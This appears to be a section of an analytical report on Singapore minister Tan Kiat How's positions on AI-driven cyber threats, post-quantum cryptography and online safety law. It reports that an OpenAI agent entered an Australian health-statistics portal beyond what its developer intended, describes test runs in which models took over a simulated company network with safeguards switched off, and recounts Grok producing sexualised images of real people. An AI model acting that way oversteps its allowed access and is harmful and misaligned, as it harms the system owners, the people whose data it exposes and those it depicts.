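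Tan's reply is harder to reconcile with his own speech of 17 April. He had told the STACK conference that experts agreed Mythos and similar developments were "a step jump in the threat landscape", and that "Pandora's box has been opened". A jump in the threat is compatible with a continuum in capabilities, and in April he also said that Mythos did not yet create fundamentally new classes of attack. Still, anyone who heard both speeches would reasonably conclude that he had become calmer. The later wording discourages boards from treating Mythos as a single emergency that will pass, but "progression" may suggest to a busy director that the usual pace of improvement is enough, when Tan was asking for urgency. Koh's message was clearer for that audience, and he repeated it after he retired in July, in an interview that CNA headlined *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way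 as before* (2026).

### How the forecasts turned out

Tan's forecast about open models was roughly right. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by that margin. If the estimate holds for Mythos, open models would have caught up with it around October or November.

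His warning about autonomous attacks came true, perhaps sooner than he expected, but not in the form he had described. In June, about a month after the reply, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian health-statistics portal. Tan had warned about attackers using AI agents, but no attacker sent this one. It was OpenAI's own system, and it went beyond what the company intended. The incident was also narrower than the end-to-end campaign he had in mind. His five requests would help an organisation keep out such an agent, since a well-defended system is harder for anyone to enter, but a government that watches only for hostile groups could miss it.

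The ministry was slow to update its answer. On 5 August, exactly three months after Tan's reply, Lee Hui Ying asked about reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously, and what the government was doing to strengthen Singapore's resilience. MDDI (2026) replied in two sentences that Tan had addressed the matter in May. His advice to organisations still applied, but he had also told Parliament that nobody had yet seen a fully autonomous campaign, and Lee was asking about new evidence on nearly the same point.

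By October, there had been no reported attack by an unsupervised AI agent on a Singapore government agency, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Tan told Parliament that Singapore "cannot wait for others to tell us", as AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports. The Australian case shows why, since the government there did not learn of the June intrusion until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The first early-warning measure Tan listed in May was close contact with technology companies.

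The UK AI Security Institute published the most direct evidence on autonomous attacks on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. These two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. In April, Mythos had been the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network. The December result shows that, seven months after Tan spoke, AI could carry out a complete intrusion on its own under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test does not show that an AI agent could defeat a power company with an alert security team.

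An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat the hardest network, while the next generation always did. Steady improvement can look like a step change on a test that a model either passes or fails, so the result does not settle whether progress is a continuum.

### AI and the move to new cryptography

Research by an AI model also raised questions about Tan's position on quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published work by an internal Claude model that included a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice mathematics, the field on which NIST's main post-quantum standards rest. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break those standards, but expected the attack to improve. The panel still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results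 and remained confident in its standards.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. In their joint statement, they withheld the details but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

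So far, these findings support Tan's choice of NIST's standards, and the lattice result gives him a reason to keep the option of changing methods. They offer less support for Singapore's timetable. In October, Teo announced guidance for organisations to complete the move by 2035, according to CSA's *Speeches*. That date is defensible if the danger is a quantum computer that nobody has yet built, but much harder to defend if AI is already finding weaknesses in present-day cryptography, and Singapore may have to bring it forward for its most important systems.

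### New duties and the October announcements

Some of what Tan asked for in May soon became compulsory. On 22 July 2026, CSA's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) set out the main changes to the rules for CII owners. CSA issued the new code a week later, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026). Several of the changes correspond to his requests:

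| Tan's request in May | Related change in the July code |
|---|---|
| Redo the risk assessment | Boards must keep a documented cyber resilience framework and review it at least once a year |
| Know what the organisation runs | Owners must keep oversight of systems that connect to their CII |
| Update faster, monitor continuously | CSA will work with owners to install threat detection across their networks |
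| Govern the use of AI | Owners must attain Level 5 of the Cyber Trust mark, which has included AI security requirements since 2025 |
| Use AI in defence | None among the main changes that CSA listed |

Mythos was only one reason for the new code. Tan had announced the review in March, and CSA cited state-backed groups as well as AI. CII owners have until the end of 2027 to obtain the Cyber Trust mark, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Privacy and Data Protection Law*, and CSA planned a second binding code for those that use cloud services. The deadline gives companies time to do the work properly, but it is a long way off if Koh was right that their current assumptions may already be out of date.

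All these duties fall on the organisations that have to defend themselves. Singapore has so far only asked AI developers for help. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others in October and asked them to tell governments immediately when something goes wrong, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He said countries now depend on these companies. He also compared the most advanced AI cybersecurity tools to powerful weapons and favoured limiting who can use them. Such limits could work against Singapore, whose new cybersecurity strategy calls for using the "best available" models in defence, as CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reports. Mythos was not among the available models in May.

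Tan's own announcements that month were more practical. On 14 October he launched a helpline for businesses that suffer a cyber incident. It should matter most to small firms, many of which have no IT team, as he had told Parliament in May. The next day, at an event of the professional association ISC2, he announced a CSA handbook on using AI coding assistants safely. The handbook follows from his request that organisations govern their own use of AI, since a programmer who accepts AI-written code without checking it may add a flaw that an attacker's AI can find.

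At the same event he outlined a national accreditation scheme for cybersecurity professionals, with a pilot from the second quarter of 2027. The scheme is meant to give them clearer career paths and help employers identify people with the right skills and experience, according to Wong (2026), in *New accreditation framework for cybersecurity professionals to be piloted in 2027*. Tan again stressed judgement and continuous learning. The scheme will be useful only if its standards change about as quickly as the attacks do, because a certificate earned in 2027 may be poor evidence that its holder can deal with attacks in 2029.

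## Online safety: his speeches and the laws his colleagues led

Tan gave one of his first speeches in Parliament, *Building Our Home On The Internet* (Tan, 2020), on 3 September 2020. It was about the harm people do to each other online, and he called for one government agency to lead the response. Singapore opened such an agency in June 2026. Three of his colleagues took the law behind it through Parliament, and there is no sign that Tan spoke in the debate.

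### Three victims and a missing agency

Tan told the House about three victims, whose names he had changed. A woman in her seventies lost more than S$10,000 after a text message threatened to freeze her bank account. A 15-year-old girl made friends online with someone who said he was 18. He then threatened to harm himself unless she met his demands, which included nude photos. The third victim was the daughter of a resident he called Mr Ong. Someone had taken inappropriate photos of her from her phone and circulated them. The family went to the police, but the social media company responded slowly, the photos stayed online and she thought about suicide.

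Tan complained that no agency was responsible for preventing and reducing online harm as a whole. One ministry taught schoolchildren about online risks, another ran digital literacy programmes and a third arranged counselling. He had left IMDA less than three months earlier, so he was criticising a system he had helped to run. He wanted a lead agency and a panel of experts that could propose new laws. His models included Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which can seek civil penalties in court, and a South Korean centre that helps victims of digital sexual crime get material deleted.

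He held almost everyone responsible for online safety. Companies should design for safety from the start, as makers of cars and appliances must. Platforms should catch problems early, parents should make it easy for children to ask for help, and everyone should join a national movement for a kinder internet. But he relied on persuasion with companies, arguing that "a safe customer, is a loyal customer". This argument is weak when the people harmed are not customers, as was his similar argument for AI testing in 2025. Mr Ong's daughter could be harmed on the platform without being its customer, while the people sharing her photos were its users.

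### Skills and "heartware"

By January 2023 the government had new online safety laws. Tan (2023), in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How*, told communication students at Nanyang Technological University that the laws required platforms to limit users' exposure to harmful content, but that "regulations alone will not be enough". He called for public education and warned of echo chambers. He also said the government had to communicate better with young people, citing the TikTok games it had used to explain vaccination as an example.

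A year later, Parliament debated a motion on digital inclusion and safety. In *Building an Inclusive and Safe Digital Society*, Tan (2024) spoke about inclusion and said that Teo would deal with trust and safety. He launched Digital Skills for Life, which covers five everyday skills, from setting up a phone to being "safe, smart and kind online". He accepted that cyberbullying, self-harm content and excessive use of social media can seriously damage mental health. His own remedies were school lessons, a toolkit for parents and "heartware", his word for how people treat one another.

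He described meeting a woman at a community centre who had lost money to an online scam and had come to learn how to avoid another. Training is well suited to her case because most scams work only if the victim does something. It would have helped Mr Ong's daughter much less once other people had her photos.

### Codes for the platforms

The law had meanwhile developed in stages. Teo (2025) described the first two in *Second Reading Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo*. In 2022, amendments to the Broadcasting Act required social media services to disable access to the worst content, such as posts advocating suicide. The 2023 Code of Practice for Online Safety then required designated services, those with the greatest reach in Singapore, to have systems that protect users, especially children. These services must moderate content, deal with users' reports and submit an annual safety report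 to IMDA. Services that break the code can be fined up to S$1 million, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article in the governing party's magazine, Petir.

A similar code for app stores followed in March 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore's Next Steps in Building Child-Safe Digital Environments*. It also requires the stores to check users' ages so that those under 18 cannot download unsuitable apps. That duty took effect a year later.

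These codes regulate platforms' systems, but a platform with good systems on paper can still fail a particular victim. IMDA found that platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports. Tong (2025), in *Second Reading Speech of the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill 2025*, told Parliament that platforms initially failed to address more than half of legitimate complaints. The government responded with the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, or Online Safety Act.

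Teo moved the bill on 5 November 2025. Rahayu Mahzam explained the new Online Safety Commission, and Edwin Tong, the law minister, explained the right to sue and the means of identifying anonymous users. None of their published speeches mentions Tan Kiat How. In *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, Rahayu Mahzam (2025) answered more than 20 members by name, but Tan was not among them. Teo did not include him when she listed members whose questions and ideas had preceded the bill. The commission looks a lot like the agency Tan had asked for, but that does not show that his speech led to it. Teo also drew on Australia's eSafety Commissioner, and Tong dated the government's work on the bill to 2021.

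### A victim's route through the Act

The commission opened on 29 June 2026 under Francis Ng, a former deputy chief prosecutor. The Act defines 13 harms, of which five are in force: online harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's identity details in order to harass them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The government has promised to add the other eight gradually.

If the photos of Mr Ong's daughter were intimate and someone posted them today from an anonymous account, she could report them to the commission immediately and for free. If she were under 18, her father could report for her. Victims of doxxing and image-based child abuse can also report immediately, but victims of harassment or stalking must first report to the platform and give it 24 hours to act, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*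 (2026).

The commission can act without proof, once it has "reason to suspect" that the harm occurred. It can then direct the person who posted the photos, the administrator of a group or the platform to stop the harm. A direction might require the platform to disable access to the photos or restrict the account. Ignoring a direction is a crime. Rahayu Mahzam (2025), in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, put the maximum fine for a company at S$500,000, plus S$50,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. An individual faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. As a further step, the commission can order internet providers to block a site or app stores to remove an app. However, an overseas platform only has to block the photos in Singapore, so people elsewhere might still see them.

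Anyone directly affected by the decision has 14 days to ask the commission to reconsider it, then another 14 days to appeal to an independent panel, for a fee of S$200.

She would need the name of the person who posted the photos to sue them. The commission can demand identity information from platforms, and it can make certain large ones take reasonable steps to obtain more, such as a verified phone number that a telecommunications company could trace. She could apply for this information within 12 months if she was considering a lawsuit. The commission would set conditions on how she could use it, and breaking them would be an offence. Someone who had registered with false details might still avoid being identified.

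She could also sue the platform, but only if it failed to take reasonable steps after she sent it a formal notice. If she won a claim over the images, the court would have to award at least S$5,000 for each one. The minimum helps because distress is hard to put a price on. Even so, the commission will matter more than the courts for most people, because anyone who sues must still gather evidence, pay lawyers and go over the events again. He Ting Ru (2025) warned in *Speech on Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* that many young victims would find this unimaginable.

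The Online Safety Commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, writes that more than 90% of those referred to platforms had been resolved. This is a promising start, but the percentage does not show whether platforms now act faster than the five days IMDA had found they took.

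### What the Workers' Party wanted to change

Only one of the three cases in Tan's 2020 speech, that of Mr Ong's daughter, clearly fits the Act. Scams are not among the 13 harms it covers, and the government deliberately left out sexual grooming, which is close to what happened to the 15-year-old.

He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party proposed adding grooming and material that encourages suicide or self-harm to the Act. She accepted that other laws dealt with parts of the problem, but said they would not give victims the Act's faster remedies. Rahayu Mahzam replied that the Penal Code covers grooming and the Broadcasting Act covers self-harm content. She added that the new Act deals with harms visible in a single post, whereas grooming may consist of many messages that look harmless individually. The commission also relies on reports, and people being groomed often do not realise it.

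The first reason is fairly strong for self-harm content, since IMDA can already order platforms to block it. The others are less convincing. Someone can encourage suicide in a single post, and the Act already covers stalking, which it defines as a course of conduct. A parent who finds the messages can report on a child's behalf even if the child sees nothing wrong. But Rahayu Mahzam said that a victim of grooming could go to the commission if the conduct also amounted to harassment or stalking, and that option might have helped the girl in Tan's speech.

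The party's other main concern was the commission's power. Low (2025), in *Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight*, wanted the commission to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that harm had occurred before it could order anything. He also asked for public-interest exceptions. Without them, he said, a woman who published her harasser's messages to warn others, or a journalist who published leaked documents about corruption, might be unlawfully disclosing private information.

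The government kept the lower threshold for the sake of speed. Rahayu Mahzam said of the exceptions that the commission could weigh fair comment and the public interest alongside other factors, and that an automatic exception would stop it from acting at all. This gives the commission flexibility but leaves the journalist unsure whether it is safe to publish. The provision covering the harm in Low's example is not yet in force, so the commission still has time to settle the point in its guidelines.

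Low also objected to a power to reduce engagement with posts without telling the people who wrote them, which he called a "shadow ban". Rahayu Mahzam gave the example of a temporary limit on posts that name someone under attack.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about the courts. The minister appoints the appeal panel, and Low wanted a further appeal to the High Court on three grounds: a point of law, whether the harm had occurred, and whether compliance was technically possible. Tong answered that rich platforms could drag victims through expensive litigation, and that judicial review would remain available. But in judicial review, judges mainly test whether a decision was lawful and do not usually decide the facts afresh. Tong's argument about litigation works well against appeals by platforms, but less well against an appeal by a private person ordered to delete a critical post. The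 need for speed is a good reason to act on suspicion at first, but a weaker reason to rule out a court appeal later. Parliament could have allowed appeals only by private individuals and kept the material offline until the court decided.

### Deepfakes and Grok

AI came up in the debate mainly in connection with sexual deepfakes. Rahayu Mahzam cited deepfake nudes of students that student-athletes at the Singapore Sports School had circulated in 2024. The Act treats an intimate image as abuse whether it is real or made by AI, and victims of fake nudes can already use it. A separate category, "inauthentic material abuse", covers realistic fakes of what a person said or did, but it is not yet in force. A teacher shown making a racist remark in a fake video may therefore have to wait to use the Act, unless the video also counts as harassment.

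AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes a case near this line, in which a content creator spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos of a stranger kissing and groping her. The commission could probably treat such videos as sexual harassment even if they were not intimate images. Her harasser was overseas, so an order to TikTok would probably help her more than a lawsuit.

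The Act covers people who share such images and the places where they appear. It is less effective against the tools that make them. This limit became clear in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users were asking Grok to make images of real adults and children in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. Cassandra Lee, a member of Parliament, asked what safeguards Singapore had required and how it assessed them before and during deployment.

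On 3 February, MDDI (2026) replied that IMDA was engaging X, which had stopped the Grok account from producing images of women and children in revealing clothing. The ministry cited the codes of practice and the coming Act, but did not describe any assessment of Grok before its release. In another reply that day, MDDI told He Ting Ru that the police had received no reports about such images as of January. The second reply did not say whether the ministry would consider a ban, and neither reply names Tan.

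Three weeks later, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and referred him to the voluntary framework and AI Verify. This answer is reasonable for watermarks, which would do little for these victims because a fake nude is humiliating even when labelled. It is weaker for filters, because X had just restricted what Grok would produce, so at least some safeguards were already practical.

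In March, He Ting Ru asked whether the government had punished X (*MDDI*, 2026). Rahayu Mahzam announced no penalty, but said the government would not hesitate to act if a platform broke the social media code (*Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, 2026). She was also studying whether chatbots needed their own safeguards. The next step, again voluntary, came on 20 July, when IMDA issued guidelines on what companies should tell consumers about their chatbots (Rajah & Tann, *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*).

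The difference in treatment is plain when the rules are set side by side:

| Who | Main online safety rules | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Designated social media services | Limit harmful content, handle reports, publish safety reports, obey the commission | Yes |
| Designated app stores | Limit harmful content, check ages | Yes |
| People who post or run groups | Avoid causing or enabling the listed harms, obey the commission | Yes |
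| AI developers | Governance frameworks, AI Verify tests, chatbot guidelines | No |

X was in both the first and last rows, which gave IMDA some leverage over Grok. A separate website that undresses people in photos would not fall under the social media code, and the commission would normally become involved only after someone had shared the result. Mandatory filters would not stop people who run open models on their own computers, but they could make the easiest tools safer. The government's wider reluctance to impose binding rules on AI developers is harder to defend here than for most uses of AI, because Parliament has already defined the harm and nobody needs a new testing standard to recognise it.

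The government has moved faster on children and social media. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced on 23 August 2026 that platforms would have to introduce more reliable age checks, and said some might face a minimum age above 13 if protections stayed inadequate, according to TechRepublic's *Singapore to Require Stronger Social Media Age Checks for Young Users* (2026). MDDI plans to bar children under 13 from having accounts. For those aged 13 to 17, it wants stronger safeguards on features such as direct messages from strangers. Such safeguards might have protected the girl in Tan's speech before any harm occurred.

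Tan seems to have said little about sexual deepfakes, chatbots or children's safety in 2025 and 2026. The deepfake he described to Parliament in May 2026 was the video call that criminals used to defraud a company. His 2020 comparison with cars and appliances, which he said must meet safety standards before anyone can sell them, is still relevant because Singapore does not yet require this of AI image generators. Tong used a similar comparison about car safety when he presented the bill.
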